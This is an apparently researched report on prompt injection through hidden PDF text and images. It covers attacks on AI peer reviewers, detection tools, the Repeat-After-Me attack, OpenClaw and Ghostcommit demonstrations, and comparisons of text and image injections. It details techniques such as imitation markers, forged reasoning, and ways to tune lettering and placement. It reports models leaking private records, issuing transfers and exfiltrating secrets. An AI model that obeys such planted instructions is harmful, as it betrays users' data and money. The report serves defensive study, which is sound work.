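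The hidden instructions worked largely because of the imitation marker. In another test, the hidden text contained an instruction for GPT-4o to use Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, so that the author could later prove that a reviewer had copied a chatbot's output. This worked in 90% of attempts on one paper and 95% on the other with the marker, compared with 0% and 5% without it. The model received the instruction in both conditions but rarely followed it unless it seemed to come from the user.

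Collu and colleagues also found that Gemini could read their hidden text, whereas Keuper found that it could not. Google may have changed the service between the two tests, or the service may already have treated short and long files differently, as Liu and Ming observed in 2026.

The reviewer's own prompt may also affect how well a hidden instruction works. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers and found that general hidden commands to be positive changed its ratings only slightly. In Keuper's experiment, the same model's acceptance rate rose from 54% to 100%. Zhu and colleagues had told the model to be critical and shown it a sample paper for each possible rating, which may have made its judgement harder to shift. Hidden instructions aimed at particular fields of the review form worked better, changing both the ratings and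 the weaknesses that the model listed.

*When Reject Turns into Accept* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, December 2025) compared 15 kinds of hidden prompt on 13 models. Some prompts used deliberate misspellings, some presented the review as a software test, and others invented endorsements by experts. The models scored papers on a scale from 0 to 35. Misspelled instructions raised Mistral Small's average score by almost 14 points. The highest rate of changed decisions among the open models was 86%. GPT-5's scores hardly changed, while those of the smaller GPT-5-mini rose by up to about 2 points.

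False endorsements sometimes backfired. Falcon 3, an open model, lowered its scores by about 4 points when the hidden text included claims that other people admired the paper. Tulu 3 raised its scores by about 7 points for many different prompts, so it probably reacted to the presence of strange text more than to its content.

According to the written method for this experiment, the researchers added white text to the PDF before converting it, but their diagram places the injection after the conversion. The results are therefore better evidence of how models respond to injected prompts than of whether the prompts survive extraction. Also, 30 of the 200 documents were empty conference templates, which have more room for improvement than real papers.

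Newer models have replaced most of the systems in these 2025 studies. More recent evidence comes from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, whose organisers used the same trick to catch reviewers. They hid an instruction in every submitted PDF for language models to include two particular phrases in the review. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that they drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was below one in ten billion.

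The phrases exposed 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models, and the conference rejected 497 papers as a result. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. That rate is high for models of early 2026, but adding two phrases to a review is a smaller request than reversing its verdict. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the failures may depend on how a model reads the PDF.

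ICML (2026) forbids authors from hiding prompts in their papers, but it does not penalise prompts that only try to detect AI reviewers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that NeurIPS, another large conference, has also adopted hidden prompts to catch AI reviews. It quotes a researcher who considers the method poor because it leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved.

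### A hidden question

Hidden text can change what an assistant does without giving it an order. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, November 2026) describes a test with an algebra quiz. The printed page had five problems and an optional challenge. A second version looked identical, but its text layer also contained a sixth problem and instructions to name the AI model, write a phrase from the film *The Shining* and deal with a cryptographic signature. Howard gave both versions to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked for a complete answer sheet.

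Neither assistant visibly obeyed the other hidden instructions, and Codex noted that it was treating notes addressed to an AI as document content. But both solved the sixth problem and mentioned that it was not on the visible page. Neither added a sixth answer when given the unaltered quiz.

Howard ran each version once with each assistant, so the test can't establish a failure rate, but it suggests why training a model to refuse suspicious commands may not be enough. The user had asked for all the answers, and an extra algebra problem fitted that request. An extra line item on an invoice would likewise fit a request to total the charges.

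### Detecting hidden text

White text within a paragraph still takes up space, so it can leave gaps that reveal it. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reported in August that a litigant had hidden an instruction telling AI models to take their side. Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case* attributes the discovery to strange white gaps in the text.

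Brown found the prompt in the preprint by searching the PDF for the word "ignore". This works only if the prompt contains the expected words in their usual spelling. When Collu and colleagues split words with hyphens or replaced letters with look-alikes, their request for Cyrillic letters still worked in 79% of attempts, down from 93%.

A more general method is to extract the text, run OCR on the drawn page and compare the two results. Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT*, describe a detector called PhantomLint that compares each block of a document this way and checks any mismatch for instructions. Its developers ran it on more than 3,000 documents and reported very few false alarms. The comparison can also reveal a doctored font, since the two readings will differ. However, OCR errors also cause mismatches, and the process is slow. Liu and Ming found that drawing the pages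 and running OCR took more than 20 seconds per academic paper.

The researchers built a faster scanner that takes less than 0.3 seconds to check a file's structure for features such as invisible text, replacement text and incomplete font tables. It raised a high-confidence font warning for 6.8% of 4,722 academic papers. The researchers checked 30 of these warnings and found no attacks. LaTeX, the typesetting system that many scientists use, often produces fonts without a proper table of letters, so a font warning is weak grounds for rejecting a file, though it does justify comparing the extracted text with the page.

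Some extraction programs filter hidden text, with limited success. OpenDataLoader removed text in a near-zero font size but passed on white text and text outside the page. The file service for the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 dropped many hidden paragraphs but often let through a few hidden characters attached to a visible code, which is enough to change an account number.

*CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) describes a collection of 29,322 PDFs, built from 4,983 base documents to compare detectors under controlled conditions. The base documents are single pages, such as invoices, memos, forms and lecture handouts, that a program generated from 14 templates. The researchers added hidden instructions to copies of them, varying the colour, size and position of the text, and checked that each instruction was present in the extracted text but invisible on the drawn page. This produced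 9,774 injected files. The other 19,548 were harmless, and many were matched controls, made from the same base documents as the injected files so that a detector could not succeed by recognising a particular layout.

The best detector combined features of the drawing commands with the extracted words. On 2,919 files that it had not seen in training, it caught 971 of 973 injections and raised 78 false alarms. That gives an F1 score of 0.960, where F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct (precision) with the share of injections caught (recall):

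F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The detector made about 80 errors on a subset containing only the injected files and their matched controls. These were nearly all of its errors, which implies that it almost never flagged an untouched original. The false alarms came from harmless files that resembled the injected ones.

PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta, caught a quarter of the injections. It received only the extracted text, which no longer showed whether a sentence had been white or off the page, and many of the instructions must have looked like ordinary text. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored perfectly, but Thienpreecha and Subramanian discounted the result because their generator had wrapped each injection in a fixed marker, which the classifier had partly learned to recognise.

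The best detector was also weak against some methods it had not seen in training. When the instruction was an acrostic, spelled out by letters spread over the text, the detector gave the injected file a higher score than its control in only 42% of pairs, slightly worse than guessing. The documents were synthetic and one page long, so the detector's strong results may not carry over to real files.

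*CrackedPDFs* leaves out scans and systems that rely only on OCR, because Thienpreecha and Subramanian wanted to know whether the PDF itself contains usable evidence of hiding, and OCR errors would have confused the answer. They used OCR only to confirm that the injected text was invisible. A scan also lacks the evidence their detector depends on, since it doesn't record white text or off-page coordinates.

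### What survives printing and scanning

Printing and scanning a document keeps only the marks that someone could have seen. Text in exactly the colour of the paper leaves no ink, text outside the page isn't printed, and metadata stays in the original file. A doctored font also loses its effect because the paper shows only the glyphs, so the assistant will read the same account number as the worker, apart from OCR errors.

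When a page is printed and scanned, tiny type may leave specks but is rarely legible. At 300 dots per inch, a common scanning resolution, one-point type is about four pixels high, which is too small to read. Somewhat larger print and faint lettering can survive, depending on the printer and the scanner.

This cleaning works only if the recipient makes the scan. OCR software often stores the text it recognizes in an invisible layer over the picture of the page, so that people can search the document. An attacker can supply a PDF that looks like such a scan but has different words in the invisible layer. An assistant that extracts text from that layer will receive those words and may pass them on to another agent.

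Scanning preserves visible text, including any instruction in a footnote, in the small print of a contract or inside the logo on an invoice. OCR will turn that instruction back into characters if the letters are large enough.

Visible text can also influence a model without containing any instruction. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reports that rewording a paper's abstract without changing its scientific content raised ratings on a ten-point scale by 1.31 with Gemini 3 Flash and by 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. The rewording took about five minutes and cost about a dollar for a ten-page paper. A hidden-text detector would find nothing in such a paper, and a human editor could hardly tell the change from ordinary polishing.

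## How often do image injections succeed against current models?

Success rates for image injections range from zero to 100%, partly because some tests give the attacker much more help than others. Chen and colleagues set four conditions for a realistic test:

- The user makes a genuine request about the image, so the planted instruction has to compete with it.
- The attacker controls only the image, and cannot change the user's words, the developer's instructions or the tools.
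- The attacker wants a specific harmful result, such as a payment to a particular account. A confused or less accurate answer does not count.
- The attack is a black-box attack, meaning that the attacker can send inputs and see outputs but cannot use the model's weights.

Most of the image experiments described so far fail at least one of these conditions. For example, some had no user request for the injection to compete with, and some required the attacker to have a model's weights.

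### A test with documents

Chen and colleagues built their own test from 100 images in DocVQA, a public collection of document images with questions about them. In each task, a user asks one of these questions about an image to which the attacker has added a line of text. The researchers tested three commercial models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three whose weights are public (Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B).

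In one version of the test, the attacker tries to extract one fact, such as a health condition or a financial event, from an invented person's private record. The developer's instructions include the record and forbid the model to reveal it. In the other version, the attacker tries to make the model call a tool with exactly the arguments the attacker chose. The model may use this tool only if the user's request explicitly requires it.

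Earlier attacks with visible text described a new task and relied on the model following it instead of the user's request. The researchers' attack, Repeat-After-Me, gives the model the opening of the answer the attacker wants and tells it to start with that. If the attacker wants a tool call, the line on the image contains the whole call. If the attacker wants private data, which they don't know, the line contains only the beginning of a sentence that the data would complete.

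As with any output, the probability of the attacker's answer is a product, here of two factors:

P( answer ) = P( opening ) × P( rest | opening )

If the attacker wants private data, the image mainly has to raise the first factor, because the second may already be high. A model that has started to state someone's medical condition tends to finish the sentence. The attack can also succeed while the model still does what the user asked. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly answered a question about a code on a form, then added that the person's nursing licence had been suspended and gave the date. In a tool-call case, the user asked about a financial document, and GPT-5.5 issued a transfer of $3,000 between two accounts named in the image.

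The table shows the share of the 100 tasks in which the attack succeeded. The last column gives the best result of any other method the researchers tried.

| Model | Private data, Repeat-After-Me | Exact tool call, Repeat-After-Me | Exact tool call, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 47% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 47% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 85% | 18% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 100% | 96% | 24% |
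| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 82% | 85% | 1% |

With 100 tasks, a rate of 47% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The equal rates for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 therefore do not prove that they are equally vulnerable, but the gap between them and Gemini 3.1 Pro is too large to be due to chance.

The commercial models were recent when the researchers tested them in 2026, but their developers have since released newer ones, which may resist the attack better.

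### How much searching the attack needs

The search allows up to 1,600 attempts per task, so the rates in the table do not show the chance that a single image will work.

In each round of the search, Claude Opus 4.6 proposes 32 wordings and a program writes each one on a copy of the image. The target model responds to each copy, and Claude Opus 4.6 scores the responses from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring wording becomes the starting point for the next round. The search ends when an attempt succeeds or after 50 rounds.

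Successful searches for tool calls took a median of 17 rounds against Claude Opus 4.7, or about 540 queries, and 12 rounds against GPT-5.5. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro the median was a single round. Chen and colleagues also measured what each part of the method contributes to the tool-call rate:

| Version of the attack | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
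| The image describes the attacker's goal | 0% | 9% | 18% | 9% |
| The image supplies the wanted answer | 4% | 6% | 32% | 32% |
| With a library of wordings from earlier attacks | 6% | 6% | 75% | 51% |
| With the full search | 47% | 47% | 85% | 77% |

Supplying the answer helps greatly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open models. It makes little difference by itself against Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, where nearly all of the success comes from the search. A test that tries only one or two fixed wordings would therefore make these two models look almost immune.

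The figures for the library may be too favourable. The researchers had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, extract patterns from earlier attacks, and they used the final version of the library for this comparison, which could already contain wordings that had worked on some of the same tasks.

The search also relies on responses that a real attacker may not be able to see. The target model produces them with the user's actual question in its input and, in the private-data test, the secret record too. An attacker who could see those responses would already have access to the private data. In practice, the attacker would have to test the attack with a guessed question and a different document.

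Chen and colleagues took wordings that the search had produced for one tool-call task and wrote them on another image, with a different user question. The success rate fell from 47% to 30% on GPT-5.5 and from 85% to 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The lower rates better reflect the risk to an office worker whose question the attacker cannot predict.

### Where the attack is weaker

The attack depends on conspicuous lettering in both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. When the researchers reduced the contrast until the injected line nearly matched the page, the success rate on both models dropped from 47% to zero. With the smallest lettering they tested, the attack succeeded 7% of the time on Claude and 5% on GPT-5.5. Moving the line from the top of the image to the centre also cut the rate, to 18% on Claude and zero on GPT-5.5.

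Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less sensitive to these changes. It still made the attacker's tool call in 77% of tasks at the lowest contrast and 76% with the smallest lettering. So a worker who glances at an invoice before uploading it might notice an attack that works on Claude or GPT-5.5 but miss one that works on Gemini. If software uploads the invoice automatically, nobody looks at it, so the attacker does not need to hide anything.

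How the image reaches the model may matter too. Chen and colleagues attached the images to the user's message. They did not test images that an agent fetches with a tool, and they expect the attack to be less effective there because developers train models to give tool results less authority. The 47% therefore applies more directly to an invoice that a user uploads than to one that an agent finds in a mailbox. The researchers also tried several simple defences, some based on OCR, but none brought the rate near zero on all three commercial models.

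### Attacks prepared on a different model

An attacker often does not know which model an assistant uses, or cannot send it hundreds of images. The attacker can instead prepare an injection against one model and then use it on another, which is called transfer. The second model receives the image directly, not through the first.

Perturbations transferred badly in this test. Chen and colleagues tried an earlier method that computes pixel changes on four versions of CLIP, and it failed in every task on all six models. A newer method, CoTTA, had a 10% success rate on tool calls with Gemini 3.1 Pro but at most 1% on private data with any model.

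Both methods work only at a fixed low resolution, which might have explained their failure. The researchers therefore built a third method that accepts larger images and puts no limit on how much the pixels can change. They optimised each image on small Qwen3-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 models at the same time. It succeeded in none of the tasks, even on the larger Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models from the same families. (A true success rate of up to about 3% could still produce no successes in 100 tasks.)

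Chen and colleagues suggest that perturbations, which often transfer between image classifiers, may transfer less well between language models because language models have far more possible outputs. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so the attacker only has to push the image across one boundary. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, different 20-token outputs, and a tool call fails if a single argument is wrong. Small differences in how two models divide text into tokens or format a conversation may be enough to make the attack fail.

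Written words transferred better, probably because they mean the same thing to any model that can read them. Tool-call images optimised against Claude Opus 4.7 also worked on the other two commercial models, succeeding in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The paper also states that 43% of the injections that worked on Claude worked on GPT-5.5 and 46% worked on Gemini, but its results do not support this reading of the 46%. That figure is 39% divided by 85%, the success rate of a direct attack on Gemini, so it measures how well the transferred injections did relative to a direct attack on the same model. The 20% and 39% are safer figures to use. The paper does not test an attacker who knows neither the model nor the user's question, so the success rate in that case is unknown, though presumably lower.

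### Why another study reports stronger transfer

Wang and colleagues report much higher rates for CrossInject, an attack that also uses perturbations computed on other models. They tested two agents, one that writes recipes from photographs of ingredients and one that writes poems about landscapes. The attacker wanted the agents to do an unrelated job, such as editing a text or classifying its sentiment. The agents ran on Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-vision, two small open models. The attack succeeded in 8% to 97% of cases, depending on the agent, model and task.

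However, the CrossInject attacker controls more than the image. The attack also places a plain written instruction in a document or web page that the agent reads, and changes what the user types. The image contains no lettering, but its perturbation makes the vision encoder's output resemble the output for a generated picture of the attacker's task, such as a person polishing a text.

The study also tested parts of the attack separately. In the sentiment task with a local document, the written instruction alone succeeded in an average of 49% of cases across the two agents and two models, while the full attack succeeded in 90%. The rate was 72% without the perturbation and 71% with random noise in its place. The perturbation therefore added about 18 percentage points to an attack that already worked most of the time through text. An earlier method that used only a perturbed image had a 0%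 success rate in every test, which is consistent with Chen and colleagues' findings.

Wang and colleagues also tested a small vehicle that ran on Qwen2-VL and had instructions to obey traffic rules. A command to drive past a stop sign succeeded in four of ten runs, and in nine of ten when the researchers also covered the sign with a computed pattern. They gave the command as though it came from the user, so this test is closer to a jailbreak than to an injection through an image.

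The next table compares these results with those of Yang and colleagues, who computed perturbations to make a model answer a different question. Each rate is for models that the attacker did not use to prepare the injection.

| Study and method | What the attacker controls or knows | Wanted result | Target models | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, perturbation | The image; knows the user's question | Answer to a different question | Six open models | 66% on average |
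| Wang and colleagues, perturbation and text | The image, the user's text and a document or web page | An unrelated language task | Two open models | 8% to 97% |
| Chen and colleagues, perturbation | The image | Private data or an exact tool call | Three commercial and three open models | 0% to 10% |
| Chen and colleagues, lettering | The image; knows the user's question | An exact tool call | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% and 39% |

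Perturbations thus transfer when the attacker wants a loosely defined result from an older open model, or when written instructions account for much of the attack's effect. Neither study that reported high success rates tested whether a perturbed image alone can make a leading commercial model issue an exact tool call.

### Differences between model families

A public competition gives a broader comparison of model families, although most of its injections were text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, for prizes totalling $40,000. The paper's co-authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were among those tested. The competition platform hid the models' names from participants to reduce bias.

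Participants knew the exact action they had to cause and the whole conversation up to the injection. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply also met the conditions for success in only about half of those.

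In eight of the 41 scenarios, the agent operated a computer through screenshots, so text planted in an advert or a sidebar reached the model as part of an image. These attacks succeeded in 3.1% of attempts overall, with rates of 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks on the same two models succeeded less often, at 8.9% and 0.6%, in scenarios where the models called tools and read the results as text. The tasks also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the image.

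These rates look tiny beside those for Repeat-After-Me, largely because the competition divides by every attempt, including the failed drafts. If each attempt had an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

P( at least one success ) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently had a p = 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would need only 139 attempts for a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, though. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scored scenarios, or about 320 per scenario. With that many independent attempts, they would be expected to succeed in about 80% of scenarios, but they succeeded in only 13 of the 37, or 35%. The model's weaknesses were evidently concentrated in certain scenarios, and persistence helped much less in the others.

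The Claude and GPT families resisted attacks better than the rest. Gemini was also more vulnerable than those two in the Repeat-After-Me tests, even though they used newer models and put the injections in images. (The two papers share three authors.) General ability explains little of the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 score about the same on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often on Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more.

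A model family's vulnerability can also change quickly. When the organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% worked on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. Part of this gap may be because some of the attacks were written for the older model.

In the replay, transfer depended heavily on which model an attack had originally succeeded against. The 44 attacks in the collection that had originally succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had originally succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who does not know the target's model would therefore do best to prepare the injection on a resistant model, as Chen and colleagues did with Claude Opus 4.7.

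Some of the successful methods were already known. Forged reasoning had the highest success rate across all attempts, at 4.3%, which fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models mistake text in the style of their own reasoning for their actual reasoning. In the replay, one of the three most successful strategies was to write out the wanted tool call in full, as Repeat-After-Me does in an image. A group of 63 nearly identical attacks told the model that it was in a simulation with a control panel. Together they succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models, so a single template can work against products from several companies.

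### Demonstrations on real products

The instructions, permissions and warnings that a product adds to a model can make an injection easier or harder. Chen and colleagues examined OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers and can connect to Discord, a group chat service. In their study, the attacker is an ordinary chat member with no authority over the agent. OpenClaw marks messages from such members as untrusted and instructs the model not to follow commands in them.

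The attack aims to change the files that OpenClaw loads into its standing instructions at every start. It proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker posts a message and an image in the chat.
2. The model calls OpenClaw's file-writing tool and adds a sentence to one of these files, for example one that approves certain actions in advance.
3. When OpenClaw next loads the file, the model receives the attacker's sentence as part of its trusted instructions.
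4. The attacker asks the agent to do something it would normally refuse or query, such as downloading and running a program.

The researchers first measured the file-writing step in a simulation of OpenClaw with 100 target tool calls. The model had to make the exact call and output nothing else that might alert the people in the chat. With text alone, even after a long search, the attack never succeeded on GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 32% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When they combined a simple text message with an optimised image, the rates rose to 90% on GPT-5.5 and 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

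The text message imitated the end of the untrusted section, so whatever followed seemed to come from the agent's owner. This attack therefore does not meet the researchers' own condition that the attacker controls only the image, and its 90% is not comparable with the 47% in the document test. It does show that an image can complete an attack that fails as text, at least with the help of accompanying text.

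Chen and colleagues then sent one of the images, with a message, to a real OpenClaw agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro in an isolated environment with invented data. The agent overwrote the file and later downloaded and ran a malicious script. This single success shows that the whole sequence can work on the actual software, but not how often it does.

Another demonstration, called Ghostcommit, targeted coding assistants in July 2026. According to Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026), the academic ASSET Research Group put instructions in a PNG image and submitted it to a software project in a pull request, a set of proposed changes. The pull request also included AGENTS.md, a text file that gives coding agents the project's rules, and this file directed them to the image. A reviewer would see ordinary code and probably not open the image.

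Nothing happens when the project accepts the change. Later, a developer asks a coding assistant for something unrelated. The assistant reads the project's rules, opens the image and follows the instructions in it. It reads the file that holds the project's passwords and access keys, then copies the contents into the new code. Hyrax's *Ghostcommit* (2026) explains that the assistant writes the passwords and keys as a list of whole numbers, disguised as a constant that records where the code came from. If the developer publishes the code, the attacker can turn the numbers back into text.

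Claude Sonnet leaked the secrets in the coding tools Cursor and Antigravity. In Claude Code, the same model read the same instructions and refused, saying it would be wrong to send out secrets. Malwarebytes reports that Claude Code refused with every model the researchers tested, and that the choice of tool affected the outcome more than the choice of model. A success rate measured on a model alone, like those for the document test, may therefore be far too high or too low for a product built on it.

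As with OpenClaw, the injection relied on text as well as the image. The text file gave the image the status of a project rule, and an assistant that found the same image in an email might have ignored it.

### Attacks by real criminals

OpenClaw, Ghostcommit, DeepKeep's hidden lettering and Trail of Bits' resized pictures were all demonstrations by researchers. None of them is evidence that criminals have stolen anything with an image injection.

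Real attacks through text are better documented. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection against agents. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examined hidden text addressed to AI on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and identified 43 attacks. About 44% tried to steal an agent's secrets, and 37% tried to make the agent work for the attacker, such as by promoting other projects or adding a backdoor to the code.

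Some of those 43 may have been tests by security researchers. Six sent data to services that researchers often use to check whether an attack works, and several targeted projects that pay for reports of security flaws. The study still counts them as attacks because the services can receive real secrets and the victim cannot tell a successful test from a theft. Because the study looked for hidden text, it cannot show whether attackers on GitHub also use images.

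Nick Brown found a hidden prompt in a preprint figure, so at least one person has planted an instruction in an image outside a laboratory.

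## Is the same instruction more dangerous as text or as an image?

An attacker who can edit an invoice can put the same instruction in its text layer or in its logo. There are good reasons to expect either placement to be the more dangerous one.

Images seem more dangerous because developers have built most protections for text. Text filters miss a sentence that exists only as pixels, and models learn to refuse harmful requests mostly from typed examples. Research on jailbreaks seemed to confirm this. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) cites an earlier attack that wrote harmful requests into pictures and succeeded 82.5% of the time on six open models.

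An instruction seems less dangerous as an image than as text because of how models are trained. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Render Before Reading* that developers teach models to follow instructions almost entirely with typed requests, while pictures appear in training mainly as things to describe or answer questions about. A model may therefore act on a typed command but treat the same command in a picture as just part of the picture's content.

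The modality gap is the attack success rate of an instruction given as text minus its success rate when given as an image. A positive gap means the instruction is more dangerous as text.

### Two instructions at once

Zhang and colleagues first measured the preference without any attack. They wrote 21 pairs of harmless but incompatible instructions, such as writing a sentence about a cat versus a dog, or answering in French versus German.

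Six models followed nearly every instruction when given one at a time, whether it was typed or in a picture, so they could evidently read the pictures and would act on them. The researchers then gave each model 21 pairs of instructions, with one instruction in each pair typed and the other in a picture. They varied which instruction was typed and which came first, and ran each of the four arrangements five times, for 420 queries per model. GPT-5.4 mini judged which instruction each answer followed.

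All six models followed the instruction more often as text than as an image. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the text version about twice as often, and Kimi-K2.6 about 300 times as often. Kimi's ratio is imprecise because, with 420 queries, it means the model followed the image version about once, and following it one more time would have halved the ratio.

Both instructions in this test came from the user and had equal authority, so it was not a prompt injection. The test shows whether a model follows the text or the image when nothing else favors either one. In a real attack, the user's request is usually typed, so an instruction in an image starts at a disadvantage.

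### The same documents as text and as page images

Liu and colleagues measured the gap by planting a command in each of 191 documents or sets of passages, each paired with a question that a user might ask about it. A model received the document either as text or as page images. The user's question and the developer's instructions were text in both cases. The instructions told the model to treat the document as untrusted and not to follow any commands in it.

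The planted commands asked for three different things:

- **Append:** answer the question, then add a marker on a new line.
- **Format:** put the marker and the answer together on one line.
- **Replace:** give a fixed phrase instead of the answer.

Each cell in the table shows the success rate as text, followed by the rate as an image.

| Model | Append | Format | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74% → 5% | 72% → 11% | 99% → 78% |
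| GPT-5-nano | 78% → 0% | 72% → 0% | 30% → 1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% → 0% | 5% → 0% | 1% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94% → 47% | 98% → 60% | 31% → 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65% → 4% | 62% → 2% | 0% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65% → 1% | 89% → 7% | 4% → 0% |

Text was at least as dangerous as images in every case, but the size of the gap varied widely. GPT-5-nano added the marker 78% of the time when the command was text and never when it was an image. Claude Haiku 5.5 also never added it when the command was an image, but its gap was small because it rarely obeyed the text either.

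Qwen3-VL-8B shows most clearly why it is risky to rely on the gap between text and images. It almost stopped adding markers when the command was in an image, but it still replaced its answer 78% of the time. Its three image rates average 31%, which doesn't reflect how it responded to any of the commands.

The five models other than Qwen resisted replacement much better than they resisted the other two commands. Replacement makes a model abandon the user's question, whereas a model can add a marker and still answer it, so models may treat the marker as harmless. If that explains the difference, Qwen lacks this added resistance to commands that make it abandon the question.

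Poor reading of images explains only a small part of the gap. When the documents contained no attack, all six models scored between 93% and 102% as well on the original questions from page images as from text. On 46 documents whose questions Qwen answered perfectly in both forms, it added the marker in 72% of cases from text and 3% from images.

*VISTA-Bench*, by a different group (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), measured how much accuracy models lose when ordinary test questions arrive as pictures. GPT-5.2 dropped from 69.5% to 57.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 81.9% to 80.3%. The injection study tested different models, but losses of this size are far too small to account for its fall from 78% to zero.

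### What an attacker can do about the gap

Liu and colleagues then used 90 of the documents to find out what makes a command in an image more effective. They ran most of these tests on Qwen.

**Type size and resolution** both strongly affected the injection's success. Raising the type size from 20 to 32 pixels increased the replacement command's success rate by more than 25 percentage points, and so did widening the page image from 704 to 1,280 pixels. Larger type helped less when the resolution was already high. A developer could make injections less effective by sending lower-resolution images, but this also worsened Qwen's answers to ordinary questions, with its score falling from about 49 to 42 out of 100 at the lowest resolution.

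A command that repeated the user's question succeeded 18 to 30 percentage points more often than a generic one, whether it was text or an image. Repeating the question therefore makes images more dangerous, but it doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between images and text, and the attacker has to guess the question. A command that also quoted the relevant evidence worked just as well in text, but in images it did worse than the generic command. Its success rate in images recovered somewhat when the researchers moved the command further from the evidence it quoted.

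Repetition helped with only some commands. Two copies close together raised the format command's success rate in images by 24 percentage points but hardly helped the append command.

The results changed most visibly when the researchers moved the command from the document's text to a separate page, before or after the document, and worded it to refer to the user's question. They also compared two kinds of marker, an ordinary phrase and a random string, and counted only exact copies. With images, Qwen added the marker in 51% of cases for phrases and 59% for strings, compared with 5% for commands inside the document. Because the wording and position changed together, the rise cannot be attributed to the separate page alone.

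The same change also reduced GPT-5-nano's gap, but by making the text attack less successful. The success rate for appended markers dropped from 78% to between 15% and 22% in text, and stayed at about 1% in images. A smaller gap can therefore mean that images have become more dangerous or that text has become less so, and a developer needs both rates to tell which.

The gap between text and images can also depend on what the attacker asks for. When Qwen was told to put an ordinary phrase in its answer's format, it succeeded in 69% of cases from text and 74% from images, a difference too small to be reliable. With a random string, the rates were 94% and 78%. When it failed, Qwen had usually attempted the command but miscopied the string, as with replacement. Such mistakes would matter to an attacker who wants a payment sent to an exact account number, but not to one who wants a false sentence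 in a summary.

### Several attempts

An attacker can try more than one version of a command. Liu and colleagues prepared 16 versions of each command, ranked them by their success on 30 documents, and tried the best ones in order on the other 60. They counted a document as successfully attacked if any version tried so far had worked on it.

For Qwen, eight attempts reduced the gap for appended markers from 37 percentage points to 3, and the format command reached 100% both as text and as an image. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the gaps for these two commands also largely closed, but the gap for replacement remained. On GPT-5-nano, a significant gap remained for all three commands however many versions the researchers tried.

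The earlier formula for repeated attempts accounts for much of this pattern. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p_text or p_image, the gap after k attempts is:

gap(k) = (1 − p_image)ᵏ − (1 − p_text)ᵏ

Suppose an instruction works in 90% of attempts as text and 50% as an image. If attempts were independent, the gap would shrink from 40 percentage points after one attempt to 0.4 points after eight, because both forms would almost always have worked at least once. If the image worked in 1% of attempts, its chance of working at least once in eight would be only about 8%, and most of the gap would remain. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why a few extra tries help an attacker greatly against Qwen and hardly at all against GPT-5-nano.

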